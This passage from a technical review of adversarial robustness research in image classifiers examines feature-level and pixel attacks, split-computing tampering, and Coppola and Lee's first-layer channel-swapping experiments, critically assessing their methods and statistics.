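Changing the pixels usually cannot alter a few channels while leaving the others untouched. If 13 of the 16 feature maps must stay exactly the same, they impose thousands more conditions than there are pixel values. Unless their kernels are very alike, any change to the pixels would then alter at least one of the 13, so the remaining three cannot be changed alone. The exception is when all 13 kernels ignore some kind of pattern. If they responded only to brightness, for instance, a change of colour at constant brightness would affect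 only the other three maps. Such exceptions are more likely when some kernels are close to zero or nearly copy others, but a typical first layer contains a variety of edge and colour detectors that together respond to almost any change.

An attacker who can change the feature maps directly can do more than one who can change only the pixels. They can reproduce any state that an attacked image would cause by writing in that image's feature maps, and they can also create states that no image would cause. Pixels have to stay between 0 and 1, whereas a feature can take any value that the computer can store.

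### Pixel attacks that aim at hidden features

Some attacks change only the image, within an ordinary pixel budget, but choose the change by its effect on the feature maps. They are designed to cause a particular kind of disturbance in a hidden layer, whereas the usual attack increases the loss at the network's output. Because they change only pixels, every feature state they produce can be reached from an image within the budget.

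One reason to target a hidden layer is transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one network to fool others. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) start from an image that already fools one network and measure how it changes the features at a chosen depth. They then search for another image, within the same limit on pixel changes, that pushes those features further in the same direction. The feature change can therefore grow without the larger pixel changes that would make the perturbation easier to see.

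On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared seven depths, numbered from 0 at the end of the first block to 6. The images transferred best to other networks when the target was depth 4, in the middle of the network. Three other networks correctly classified between 84% and 91% of the images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, but between 42% and 57% after those images were refined at depth 4. Depths 5 and 6 worked best for fooling the original ResNet-18.

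Huang and colleagues explain why the middle layers work best by two opposing effects. In early layers, the starting image's feature change poorly matches the direction that would fool many networks, and much nonlinear computation remains. Both problems diminish with depth. Near the end, however, the attacked network's decision boundary becomes almost flat in feature space, flatter than a boundary shared by many networks would be, so following it helps less. To check the first part of the explanation, they started from images that already fooled several networks. This improved the results most in the early layers, so the starting image caused part of those layers' disadvantage.

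Hidden features can also help an attacker get past defences. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) trained a small extra classifier on the features of an intermediate layer, then changed the image to raise that classifier's loss. They first tried this on the 17th convolutional layer of a naturally trained network, and the final output became wrong. They then attacked seven networks with published defences that had seemed robust to PGD, targeting one residual block (a short group of layers with a shortcut around it) at a time. Images made by attacking an early block often fooled the complete network, which surprised Yu and colleagues. Evidently, the features inside a network can be unstable even when the output loss hardly changes near an image.

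The same approach can target a single channel. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined an earlier attack that tries to change all 512 channels of a middle layer in VGG16 as much as possible. It strongly disrupted one channel and moderately disrupted a handful of others, while about 83% were hardly affected. The most disrupted channels all responded to similar circular textures. Nakka and Alahi therefore trained separate perturbation-producing networks, called generators, to target one channel each, and kept the 40 that transferred best. With one attempt per image, the first-ranked generator changed the prediction for 84.0% of images on average across 16 other convolutional networks, compared with 71.5% for the earlier attack. They used the layer chosen in previous work and tested no others, because training hundreds of generators for each layer would have taken too much computation. Their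 result therefore does not show which depth is best.

None of these comparisons found the first convolution to be the best target, but none tested it properly. The shallowest layer in Huang and colleagues' main experiments was the end of the first block, and Yu and colleagues attacked residual blocks, which come after the first convolution.

There is an algebraic reason to expect little from attacking the first layer. Before the ReLU, the total squared change in its feature maps depends only on the perturbation and the kernels, not on the image or its class. Apart from the limits on valid pixel values, the same perturbation therefore maximises this change for every image. It would be a texture to which the kernels respond strongly, probably of intermediate frequency, given the energy profiles that Chowers and Weiss measured. Such a texture disturbs the layer, but the calculation doesn't favour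 patterns that would make the network classify a ship as a frog. Deeper features carry more information about class, because the layers in between have combined edges and colours into patterns that differ between classes.

### Changes made directly inside the network

Researchers also perturb features directly, whether or not an image could produce the resulting features. As with pixels, the direction of the change matters more than its size. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018) added small changes at many layers of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, using directions from loss gradients computed for images of other classes. These changes made the network misclassify the data, whereas random changes of the same intensity left the two classes they plotted clearly separable. The gradient-based changes were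 adversarial only when applied inside the network, not when applied to the pixels.

Adversarially trained networks resist perturbations of the image, but Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* that they remain highly susceptible to small perturbations of their hidden layers. Feature maps can have more dimensions than the image, which helps explain this result. Adversarial training on images exposes the later layers only to feature states that images can produce, and direct perturbations can go well outside them.

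Feature changes are also specific to one network. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with two imaginary networks that represent images differently inside. Both give the same output for every image, so a pixel attack has the same effect on both. The first network computes features φ(x) and multiplies them by output weights v. The second rotates the features and adjusts its output weights to compensate. If an attacker instead adds δ to the features, the first network's output changes by v · δ and the second's by v · Qδ, where Q is the rotation.

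For a random rotation in H dimensions, the second change is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder. When δ is the best choice against the first network, the average size of the second change is about √(2/(πH)) times that of the first. This ratio is about 0.6% for a 16-channel first layer with H = 16,384 outputs.

Real networks are not random rotations of each other, so Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds, and searched for a single perturbation that would make networks classify 20 images of one class as another class. Pixel perturbations also worked on networks not used in the search. Hidden-layer perturbations worked on the networks they were made for but rarely on others, and using up to seven networks in the search did not make them transfer better.

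Layer 1, the earliest of the four hidden depths Gupta and colleagues tested, was a partial exception because its perturbations sometimes transferred to some extent. They suggest that the networks' representations have not yet diverged much at that point, which agrees with the similar energy profiles of different first layers. Layers with similar profiles are still not interchangeable, because the same kernel can be channel 3 in one network and channel 11 in another. A change designed for channel 3 of the first network then alters a different feature in the second.

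Channel swapping lies between pixel attacks and free changes to the features. Coppola and Lee divide the network into two parts, one that ends with the layer under study and one that contains everything after it. They run the first part on a clean image, which gives feature maps h, and on an attacked version of the same image, which gives h′. For a chosen set of channels Φ, they then assemble a mixture:

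channel i of the mixture = h′ᵢ if i is in Φ, and hᵢ otherwise

The second part of the network processes the mixture as usual. They call this procedure Adversarial Intervention.

Each swapped feature map comes from a real image within the attacker's budget, so under an l∞ attack no value of the convolution's output can differ from the clean one by more than ε‖w‖₁, where w is the kernel. Swapping is therefore much more constrained than adding an arbitrary perturbation to the features. If Φ contains all the channels, the mixture is the attacked image's own set of feature maps. If Φ is smaller, usually no image could produce the mixture, and this includes the mixture of three attacked and thirteen clean channels that broke the ResNet-20.

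Swapping can therefore help identify which channels are responsible for the damage, though a pixel attacker could not normally do it. However, the later layers have never encountered feature maps from two different images at once, so some of the errors might come from the mismatch between channels rather than the attacked channels' content. Mismatch alone cannot explain the collapse, because most other sets of three channels had little effect in the same network.

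### Who could alter feature maps directly?

Changing feature maps requires access to a classifier's internal computation, which someone who only submits pictures doesn't have. Someone who controls the whole computation could change them, but could just as well overwrite the final answer. Split computing falls between these cases. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) describes it as dividing a trained network into a head on the user's device and a tail on a server. The device sends feature maps instead of the picture, and anyone on the route between the device and the server might be able to read or change them.

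Much of the concern about these transmissions is that someone could read them. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) presents a method that reconstructs the original picture from the features and needs fewer than 4,096 image-feature pairs to train. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) protects the data from servers that are curious but assumed to follow the protocol, which excludes tampering.

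Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, studied tampering, assuming an insecure communication network on which an attacker can alter the features unnoticed. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the neural networks classified correctly and measured how often PGD changed the answer when it perturbed the pixels or the output of one of a neural network's five blocks, with the same numerical budget in each case.

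| Where the change is made | VGG16, budget 0.003 | VGG16, budget 0.015 | ResNet-152, budget 0.003 | ResNet-152, budget 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 98.8% | 99.9% | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Output of the first block | 50.3% | 98.5% | 65.5% | 99.1% |
| Output of the third block | 22.3% | 93.5% | 43.1% | 98.5% |
| Output of the last block | 6.5% | 35.2% | 1.6% | 7.3% |

The difference was larger for an attack that uses only the network's scores and not its gradients. At a budget of 0.015, it fooled VGG16 on 98.8% of the pictures when it perturbed the pixels and on 22.1% when it perturbed the first block's output.

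These figures are consistent with the claim that direct access gives an attacker more power, because the same numerical budget can change the features more when it is applied to pixels. With the example kernel, a pixel budget of 0.003 can shift a first-layer output by 0.016, more than five times the change allowed to an attacker limited to 0.003 per feature, and later layers can widen the gap. If the direct attacker could make changes as large as the pixel attack causes in the same layer, copying the attacked image's features would guarantee the same success. The table compares the attacks under only one rule for limiting the size of the changes.

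Zhang, Abdi and colleagues also prove a theorem that attacking features is less effective than attacking pixels at the same level of distortion. The theorem defines distortion as the information about the correct label that is lost between the network's input and the attacked layer. The experiments instead hold the numerical budget constant, so they do not test the theorem directly. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, however, accuracy and estimated information both fell as the budget grew, and both usually stayed higher when the attack was on the features. At a budget of 0.10, accuracy was 1.2% for pixel changes and 20.6% for changes after the second convolutional layer.

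The fall in success with depth is also hard to interpret, because the budget is the same at every depth regardless of how large the clean features are. A change of 0.003 may be a much larger share of the signal in one block than in another. Dividing each change by the size of the clean features would give a fairer comparison.

Many split systems compress the features before sending them, which leaves an attacker fewer numbers to alter. Reducing a ResNet-152's transmitted features to 12 channels made the attacks less successful than on the uncompressed network. Reducing them further to three channels generally made the attacks more successful again and cut clean accuracy from 77.5% to 70.0%.

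None of these measurements concerns the output of the first convolution, and attackers are unlikely to tamper with it in practice. Splitting a ResNet-20 after its first layer would mean sending 16,384 numbers instead of the 3,072 in the original image, which increases the traffic that splitting is meant to reduce.

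## Which first-layer channels break a model when they alone are perturbed?

In 2024, Coppola and Lee tested every possible set of first-layer channels in their ResNet-20 and identified the three that break it. For each set, they replaced the clean feature maps with attacked ones and recorded the network's outputs.

Earlier studies of individual channels mainly measured how much a channel's values change when someone attacks the image (its sensitivity). A channel can change a lot without affecting the answer, because later layers may give it little weight. Swapping channels tests their effect on the answer directly.

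### The four steps of Adversarial Intervention

The procedure splits the network into g_A, which ends with the layer under study, and g_B, which contains all later layers.

1. Run g_A on a clean image x to get its feature maps h, then run g_B on h to get the clean logits z.
2. Attack the image by any method to get x′, and run g_A on x′ to get the attacked feature maps h′.
3. Choose a set of channels Φ and replace those channels of h with the same channels of h′.
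4. Run g_B on the mixture and compare its logits and predicted class with the clean ones.

The third step uses a mask m, which has the value 0 for every channel in Φ and 1 for every other channel:

h^Φ = m · h + (1 − m) · h′

The number of channels in Φ is called γ. There are 560 ways to choose three channels from 16.

Coppola and Lee measured the damage in two ways. The average effect on logits (AEL) is the Euclidean distance between the clean logits and the mixture's logits, averaged over the test images:

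AEL(Φ) = average of ‖g_B(h) − g_B(h^Φ)‖₂

The average effect on accuracy (AEA) is the share of images that the network gets wrong after the swap:

AEA(Φ) = 1 − (share of images still classified correctly)

The experiments used only clean images that the network classifies correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%, and an effect of 98% means the network still classifies 2% of the images correctly after the perturbation.

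AEL measures any change in the logits, whether helpful, harmful or irrelevant, while AEA measures only changes in the predicted label. For example, adding 1 to all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network gives a distance of √10, or about 3.2, but changes neither the prediction nor any class probability.

Each measure also has a version for a single channel j, which averages over all sets of size γ that contain j:

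AEL(j, γ) = average of AEL(Φ) over all Φ of size γ with j in Φ

When three of the 16 channels are perturbed, each channel's score is an average over the 105 sets that contain it. A channel that does nothing by itself still gets a positive score, because any given damaging channel appears in 14 of those sets. The single-channel scores are therefore useful for ranking channels, but they measure the damage each channel does alone only when γ is 1.

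### The three networks

Coppola and Lee applied the procedure to the first convolutional layer of three naturally trained networks. One separates handwritten 3s from 7s, one is the ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, and one classifies images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. None of the test images were used in training. The main experiments used Auto-PGD.

| | MNIST, 3 versus 7 | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
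|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 convolutional layers and 1 fully connected layer | ResNet-20 | EfficientNetV2 |
| First-layer channels | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Clean test accuracy | 98.92% | 92.27% | 96.07% |
| Auto-PGD budget (l∞) | 0.30 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Accuracy under Auto-PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Numbers of channels swapped | 1 to 16 | 1 to 16 | 1 to 4 |
| Possible sets of those sizes | 65,535 | 65,535 | 41,448 |

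They stopped at four channels on Imagenette because the number of sets grows too fast. Sets of five would have added another 201,376.

### How few channels are enough?

Swapping a single channel of the ResNet-20 lowered its accuracy by up to 19%. Swapping the worst sets of three lowered it by more than 90%, and Coppola and Lee report 98% for the very worst set. Only a handful of the 560 sets did this much damage, and most had small effects. The channels that scored highest in sets of three also did the most damage alone.

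Perturbing three channels together does more damage than the sum of perturbing each alone. If no single channel makes more than 19% of images fail, then at most 57% can fail when only one of the three is changed. Since 98% fail when all three change together, at least 41% must be classified correctly after each single-channel change and fail only when two or three channels change at once. This would be expected if perturbing each channel reduces the correct class's lead in the logits and the label changes only when that lead is gone.

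An accuracy of 2% is also well below the 10% that guessing would give with ten classes. This suggests that the attacked channels push the later layers away from the correct class, since merely erasing information should only lower accuracy towards 10%.

The other two networks needed different numbers of channels:

- On Imagenette, certain sets of four channels out of 32 reduced accuracy by more than 50%. Coppola and Lee had expected a wider layer to be more redundant and therefore harder to disrupt, but four of 32 is a smaller share of the layer than three of 16.
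- On MNIST, no single channel had a major effect on accuracy. Serious damage began when they swapped almost half the channels, and certain sets of seven cost more than 70%. They suggest that the task is simple and the learned features are redundant.

The ResNet-20 was also vulnerable to combinations other than the trio that broke it. When Coppola and Lee swapped seven channels, most of the 11,440 possible sets had large effects on the output. Only 715 of those sets, about 6%, contain all three channels of any given trio, so other combinations must also have large effects. Some sets of seven had negligible effects, even though nearly half of the layer's feature maps came from the attacked image.

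In all three networks, the ranking of channels by their effect on the output stayed fairly stable as more channels were swapped. The ResNet-20 and the MNIST network each have 16 channels, so there are 16 ways to take 15 channels from the attacked image and leave one clean. A channel's score is its average over all of these sets except the one in which it is clean. The score is therefore highest for the channel whose excluded set does the least damage, which is the channel that gives the most protection when kept clean. To the extent that the rankings for one and for 15 channels agree, the channels that do the most harm alone are also the most helpful to restore. Differences between channels are harder to detect in larger sets because each score includes the effects of many other channels.

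### Why do other attacks need more channels?

Coppola and Lee repeated the experiment on the ResNet-20 with HopSkipJump and with Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack. Both attacks fool the network on more than 98% of images when all 16 channels carry the perturbation. But swapping in only three channels from the attacked image had little effect on accuracy with either attack. Accuracy dropped severely only when almost all the channels were swapped.

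The effects on the logits were smaller than with Auto-PGD, but some channels still disturbed the logits significantly more than others. Sets of channels that ranked high under one attack also ranked high under the other two, and the correlation between attacks was high for sets of one, three and seven channels.

Coppola and Lee conclude that the attacks affect the network's hidden features through different mechanisms, and that the two additional attacks spread their perturbations more widely across the channels. They did not test a simpler possible explanation, which is that these attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so a partial swap does not reach it. The rest of this subsection is an analysis of that possibility.

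*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into fixed-budget attacks, such as Auto-PGD, and minimum-norm attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, which look for the smallest change that succeeds. Minimum-norm attacks don't aim for more confident errors, because those need larger perturbations. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines its task so that any wrong label is enough.

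Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD keeps searching after the label changes, so it can go far past the decision boundary. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) followed 1,000 images through 100 steps of a PGD-like attack that targeted a chosen wrong class on a ResNet-50. The network's confidence in its top class reached almost 100% within a few steps, but the highest logit kept rising for the rest of the attack.

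Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for how far to go. The full form of its success term is

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

where Z(x′) are the logits, t is the target class and κ is the confidence. With κ at zero, the attack gains nothing from increasing the target's lead once the target is ahead. With κ at 40, it gains until the lead reaches 40. Carlini and Wagner used zero in their own tests, and zero is also the default in the current version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the software library that Coppola and Lee used. They do not state their own setting.

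According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), any slight further change to an adversarial image made with zero confidence may restore a non-adversarial prediction. Carlini and Wagner found that even rounding pixels to whole brightness levels slightly weakened their images, and they sometimes had to adjust individual pixels afterwards to compensate. The binary search in HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, also stops barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Restoring several whole channels to their clean values is a much larger change than rounding.

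A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose the correct class leads by M in the clean image, and a wrong class leads by o after the full attack. The attack has then moved the difference between the two logits by M + o. If swapping a set of channels produces a share s of that movement, the label changes when

s · (M + o) > M, which means s > M / (M + o)

Suppose the correct class leads by 5 on a clean image. If a minimum-norm attack puts the wrong class ahead by 0.1, the swapped channels must supply 98% of the attack's full effect to change the prediction. If Auto-PGD puts the wrong class ahead by 15, they need to supply only 25%. Three channels that supply 40% of the effect under both attacks would therefore break the network under Auto-PGD but leave its accuracy unchanged under the minimum-norm attack.

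This calculation assumes that the effects of the channels roughly add up. Carlini and Wagner found some support for this. As they moved gradually from clean images to attacked ones, the target's logit rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. Because the first convolution is linear, each step moved every channel's output the same fraction of the way from its clean value to its attacked one. A swap changes some channels completely and others not at all, so the support is only indirect.

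The explanation also fits the agreement between rankings. AEL has no threshold, so it includes a set's 40% share of the effect whether or not the label changes. Smaller perturbations would lower all the AEL values without changing their order. The high correlation does not rule out a more even spread of effects, though, because it could remain just as high if every set had a similar extra effect under one attack.

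Two simple experiments could test whether the stopping point explains the difference between attacks. One would stop Auto-PGD as soon as the label changes and check whether three channels are still enough. The other would run Carlini and Wagner's attack with a high confidence setting. When Ozbulak and colleagues did this on their ResNet-50, with κ at 40, the logits rose even more than under the PGD-like attack. If three channels of the ResNet-20 were enough for such images, the stopping point would explain most of the difference, and no separate mechanism would be needed.

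### How far do the results reach?

All the numbers come from one study, in which Coppola and Lee report one trained network for each of three datasets. No one appears to have published a replication as of December 2026. Training the same ResNet-20 from another random start would produce different kernels, and the smallest set that breaks it might have two channels or six. In all three networks, some channels matter far more than others. But the networks differ in design, task and budget, so comparing them cannot explain why breaking one takes seven channels and breaking another takes four.

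The experiments also cover only the first convolutional layer, although the procedure works at any layer. Coppola and Lee began with the idea that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the network, which would make channels in shallow layers a leading cause of failure. If a few channels in the tenth layer could break the network just as easily, the concentration of damage would be a general property of the network's layers, not a special weakness of the first.

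The swap experiment also lacks a random control. Swapping in an attacked feature map introduces a change with both a size and a pattern, and either could lower accuracy. Coppola and Lee found that channels with larger kernel weights tended to rank higher, so the worst channels may just receive the largest changes. Adding a random change of the same size to the same three feature maps could separate size from pattern. If accuracy stayed high, the pattern would be responsible. Random noise in the pixels would not be an adequate control, because most of it cancels within a kernel.

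The choice of attack also affects which channels appear harmless. Auto-PGD optimized each perturbation to fool the complete network, with all 16 channels attacked. If swapping a set of channels has little effect, the attack made little use of them, but they may still be vulnerable. An attack designed for that set alone might do much better if it computed its gradient through the mixture, with the other channels held at their clean values. Coppola and Lee describe the low-ranking channels as more robust, but their experiment doesn't establish this.

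Coppola and Lee's significance tests add little evidence. To compare two channels j and k, they used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether one group of values tends to be higher than another. One group held the AEL values of all sets containing j but not k, and the other held those of all sets containing k but not j. For sets of three, each group has 91 values. The test assumes that the values are independent, but sets in the same group share channels, and every pair of partners that appears with j also appears with k. There are also 120 pairs of channels to compare, so about six would look significant by chance at a threshold of 0.05 if all channels were alike.

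The larger problem is that the tests address the wrong kind of uncertainty. Coppola and Lee tried every set of three, so there is no wider population of sets to generalise to. The results could vary with the choice of images and the random start of training, which only new images and retrained networks would reveal. For the ResNet-20 itself, the difference between a 98% drop and a marginal one is too large to need a test.

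### Can the network's response to an impossible state be trusted?

Adversarial Intervention is a form of activation patching, a standard method for studying which parts of a network cause its behaviour. *PatchLens* (2026) describes activation patching as replacing an internal value with the one a different input would have produced, then observing the output. In its example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum sentence but inserts one activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to cause the change in that context. Coppola and Lee do the same with an attacked and a clean image, though they do not call it activation patching.

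Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examine a known weakness of the method in detail in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. A patched state combines parts of two real states, but the combination may never occur naturally. In their simplest example, the natural states of two internal values fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first value from the real state (r, 0) and the second from the real state (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. They prove that unless the set of natural states is a box aligned with the axes, some swap of this kind produces a state outside it. They also measured such departures for three common methods, all on language models.

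First-layer channels do not vary independently, because they are all computed from the same pixels. Suppose two edge detectors have opposite signs and each is followed by a ReLU. If neither has an offset, at most one of them can be positive at any position. If the first is slightly positive in the clean image, an attack can reverse the faint edge so that the second is positive instead. Replacing only the second channel with its attacked version then makes both positive. A second-layer kernel that adds the two could give a response that no image would produce.

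Grant and colleagues show how this can mislead with a small constructed network that has two classes, A and B, and three hidden units with ReLUs. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ from its four inputs. This sum is zero or negative for every natural example of either class, so natural examples never activate the unit. They then add the average difference between the classes to an example of class B, which changes it from [0, 0, 1, 0] to [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5]. The sum rises to 0.5, which activates the third unit while the other two stay at zero, and the network answers "A". It reaches that answer through a pathway that natural examples of class A never use, but the result could be mistaken for evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

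A similar mismatch between perturbed and clean channels could contribute to the collapse of the ResNet-20. Perturbing most other sets of three channels is harmless, but this does not rule out the explanation, because the mismatch is largest for the channels that change most under attack.

The mixtures are at least close to real states. Each of their feature maps comes from one of two images that differ by at most 8/255 per pixel value, whereas Grant and colleagues mention patching experiments that multiply internal values by up to 15. This closeness is only weak reassurance, because adversarial examples are themselves small changes with large effects.

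The stability of the rankings is better evidence. With one channel swapped, the mixture is close to the clean image's state, and with 15 swapped it is close to the attacked image's state, which an actual image also produces. If the same channels matter most in both cases, they are unlikely to matter only because more even mixtures create unusual states.

Grant and colleagues argue that whether a departure from natural states is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support, but they admit that they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. For the ResNet-20, the swap directly shows that the nineteen later layers give wrong answers when three of their 16 input channels change by amounts that a real attack causes. This holds whether or not an image could produce the mixture. The swap can only suggest that a real attack on the pixels succeeds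 because of those three channels, since that is a claim about a natural process and the swap creates an unnatural state.

The reverse swap would be a better test of the second claim. It would restore only the three worst channels of an attacked image to their clean values and leave the other thirteen attacked. If the network then recovered the correct label, the attack would depend on those three. Coppola and Lee tried all sets of 13 channels on CIFAR-10, so they must have run this case, but they do not report its accuracy separately. No image could produce this combination of channels either, but mismatched channels are more likely to cause errors by accident than to restore the right answer on thousands of images.

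The first layer also allows a check that deeper layers do not. Its output before the ReLU is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, so when no valid image produces a given mixture of feature maps, one can calculate which valid image comes closest. If the whole network still gave the wrong answer on that image, the mismatch between channels would not be needed to explain the error.

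## Why do some channels do more damage than others?

In the channel-swapping experiments, the channels with the largest effects tended to have the largest kernels, as measured by l2 norm. Coppola and Lee found a positive correlation between kernel norm and the channel's vulnerability rank, which they describe as strong. They suggest that larger weights may cause more damage because they multiply the pixel values, including any adversarial noise, by larger numbers. They call for experiments on more datasets and models.

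The correlation rests on fewer observations than Coppola and Lee's plot suggests. Each point represents one channel with a given number of channels swapped, from 1 to 15, so every kernel appears 15 times with the same norm. The rankings hardly change with the number of swapped channels, so a layer with 16 channels provides roughly 16 separate observations, not 240. Coppola and Lee also compared the rank with the standard deviation of each kernel's weights, but this is nearly the same measurement as the norm. For 27 weights with mean m and standard deviation s, the l2 norm is √27 · √(s² + m²), so the norm is proportional to the standard deviation whenever the weights average zero, as they do in an edge detector.

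### Does a larger kernel make a channel more vulnerable?

Larger kernel weights amplify the clean signal as well as the perturbation. If a kernel has 27 weights, all 0.2 or −0.2, and we double them, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift its output by 0.339 instead of 0.169. But the kernel's response to every clean edge also doubles, so the shift is the same fraction of the signal as before.

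Batch normalisation then removes the difference, because the channel's mean and standard deviation σ double along with the weights. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the normalised channel is unchanged for both clean and attacked images. A standard ResNet-20 has batch normalisation directly after its first convolution. Doubling any first-layer kernel in such a network and updating the stored mean and standard deviation would therefore give the same logits for every image and every swap. The kernel's norm would double without changing the channel's vulnerability, so the norm alone cannot be the cause.

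What matters is the shift that remains after normalisation. Under an l∞ budget ε, the largest possible shift at one position is

ε · ‖w‖₁ · |γ| / σ

where γ is the factor that batch normalisation learns for the channel. The l2 norm leaves out both γ and σ, and Coppola and Lee's main attack was an l∞ attack, for which the l1 norm sets the limit. Naturally trained kernels with equal l2 norms probably have fairly similar l1 norms, because most of them spread their weight over several pixels. A trained network stores everything in the formula except the budget, so it would be easy to check whether this quantity predicts the ranking better than the l2 norm does.

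The correlation could also come from weight decay, a common training penalty that shrinks all weights. If the later layers don't use a channel, its kernel receives almost no gradient, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Swapping that channel has little effect because the later layers don't use it, not because its kernel is small. Some of the near-zero kernels that Gavrikov and Keuper found in public models may have arisen this way.

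### Movement and response

The effect of swapping a channel depends on how far the attack moved it and on how strongly the later layers respond to that movement. If Δh is the change in the channel's feature map and Δz the resulting change in the logits, then

‖Δz‖ = ‖Δh‖ × ( ‖Δz‖ / ‖Δh‖ )

The damage a channel does depends on how much the perturbation changes its feature map and how much the network's output changes per unit of that change. The second factor depends on the weights in later layers and on the pattern of the change, since a change that resembles an object's outline may affect the output more than scattered noise of the same size.

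Suppose an attack moves channel A by 4 units and the logits change by 0.5 per unit, while it moves channel B by 0.5 units and the logits change by 4 per unit. Swapping either channel changes the logits by 2. A first layer that let less of the perturbation through would help with A, but B does damage mainly because the later layers are so sensitive to it. Coppola and Lee's average effect on logits combines the size of the channel's change with the logits' sensitivity to it, and they report neither factor separately, so their results cannot distinguish A from B. The channel rankings agree under three different attacks, but that doesn't separate the two factors either, because the kernels and the later weights were the same each time.

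Other researchers have measured the factors one at a time. In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much each channel moves under attack. They call a whole channel a "neuron", and define its sensitivity as the average absolute difference between its values on a clean image and on the attacked version. They examined several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on 200 ImageNet classes, and report that adversarial training works mainly by reducing this sensitivity. To relate movement to the final answer, they used the penultimate layer, where a channel's contribution to a class is its value times a weight. They concluded that the channels that move most there also contribute most to the wrong answer, but this need not hold in the first layer.

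Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, measured response. They asked how much the value of one neuron must change, with all others fixed, before the predicted class changes. For the features that feed the final layer, this has a simple answer:

required change = (lead of the correct class) / (weight to the wrong class − weight to the correct class)

If the correct class leads by 5 and the two weights are 0.3 and −0.2, the neuron has to rise by 10 to erase that lead. Earlier layers have no such formula, and Suri and Evans did not test them.

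They then searched for pixel perturbations that would push one chosen neuron by the required amount. On a naturally trained VGG-19 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, targeting the most sensitive neuron fooled the network on 34.1% of images. Trying each of the 16 most sensitive neurons in turn fooled it on 99.9%, the same as ordinary PGD. The perturbations also moved other neurons, so this does not prove that one neuron was responsible for each error. Removing the most sensitive 20% of neurons lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3, whereas removing nearly half of the features, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference.

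Suri and Evans also trained a network with a penalty on strong responses. It kept 92.9% clean accuracy, and PGD's success rate fell to 49.5%, slightly below the 50.7% for an adversarially trained network. But their own attack on 16 neurons fooled the penalised network on 66.9% of images. Since this narrower attack did better than PGD, part of the apparent gain in robustness was probably gradient masking.

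A channel's movement and the change required to flip the answer both depend on the channel's scale, which is arbitrary. In a network without shortcuts, one can double a channel's values after the ReLU and halve the next layer's weights on it without changing any output. This doubles both measurements but leaves their ratio unchanged, so dividing the movement by the required change would be a fairer way to compare channels.

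### Patterns that are faint in natural images

A network can respond very strongly to a pattern that natural images hardly contain and still lose no accuracy on those images. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) showed this in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* by deliberately making networks more fragile.

Their simplest case is a linear classifier that computes w · x and chooses between two classes by the sign. Suppose there is a pattern u, of length 1, for which u · x is zero on every natural image. Replacing w with w + ku changes no natural image's score, whatever the value of k. The distance from an image to the decision boundary, however, is

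|w · x| / ‖w + ku‖

and this shrinks towards zero as k grows. If w has length 1 and is perpendicular to u, setting k to 10 brings the boundary about ten times closer. Tanay and colleagues tried this on handwritten 3s and 7s, using the principal component along which the images varied least. With k anywhere from 0 to 100, the error rate stayed at 2.0%, while ever smaller perturbations were enough to turn a 3 into a 7.

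Tanay and colleagues then altered the first layer of a four-layer, fully connected network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. This layer turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features. They changed its weights so that the 32 faintest patterns in the images drove the 32 strongest patterns in the features. Test accuracy was 92.0% before and after the change, but the median l2 perturbation needed for a confident wrong answer fell from 1.5 to 0.067. A first layer can therefore make a whole network fragile, even if every later weight stays the same. Tanay and colleagues set these weights by hand, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such a layer.

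The attack is also harder to carry out on a CNN. Tanay and colleagues found that it worked best in early layers, but the early layers of modern networks have small kernels, which leave too few directions to alter. A 3×3×3 kernel can respond to only 27 independent patterns, compared with 3,072 for the fully connected layer. They expected an effective version to require changing several convolutional layers together.

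CNNs can still learn to use faint patterns. In another experiment, Tanay and colleagues added an imperceptible signal to some CIFAR-10 training images and gave these images the same label. They built the signal from the principal components that account for the last 0.5% of the variance. A 16-layer residual network became extremely vulnerable to the signal even when only 0.1% of its training images contained it.

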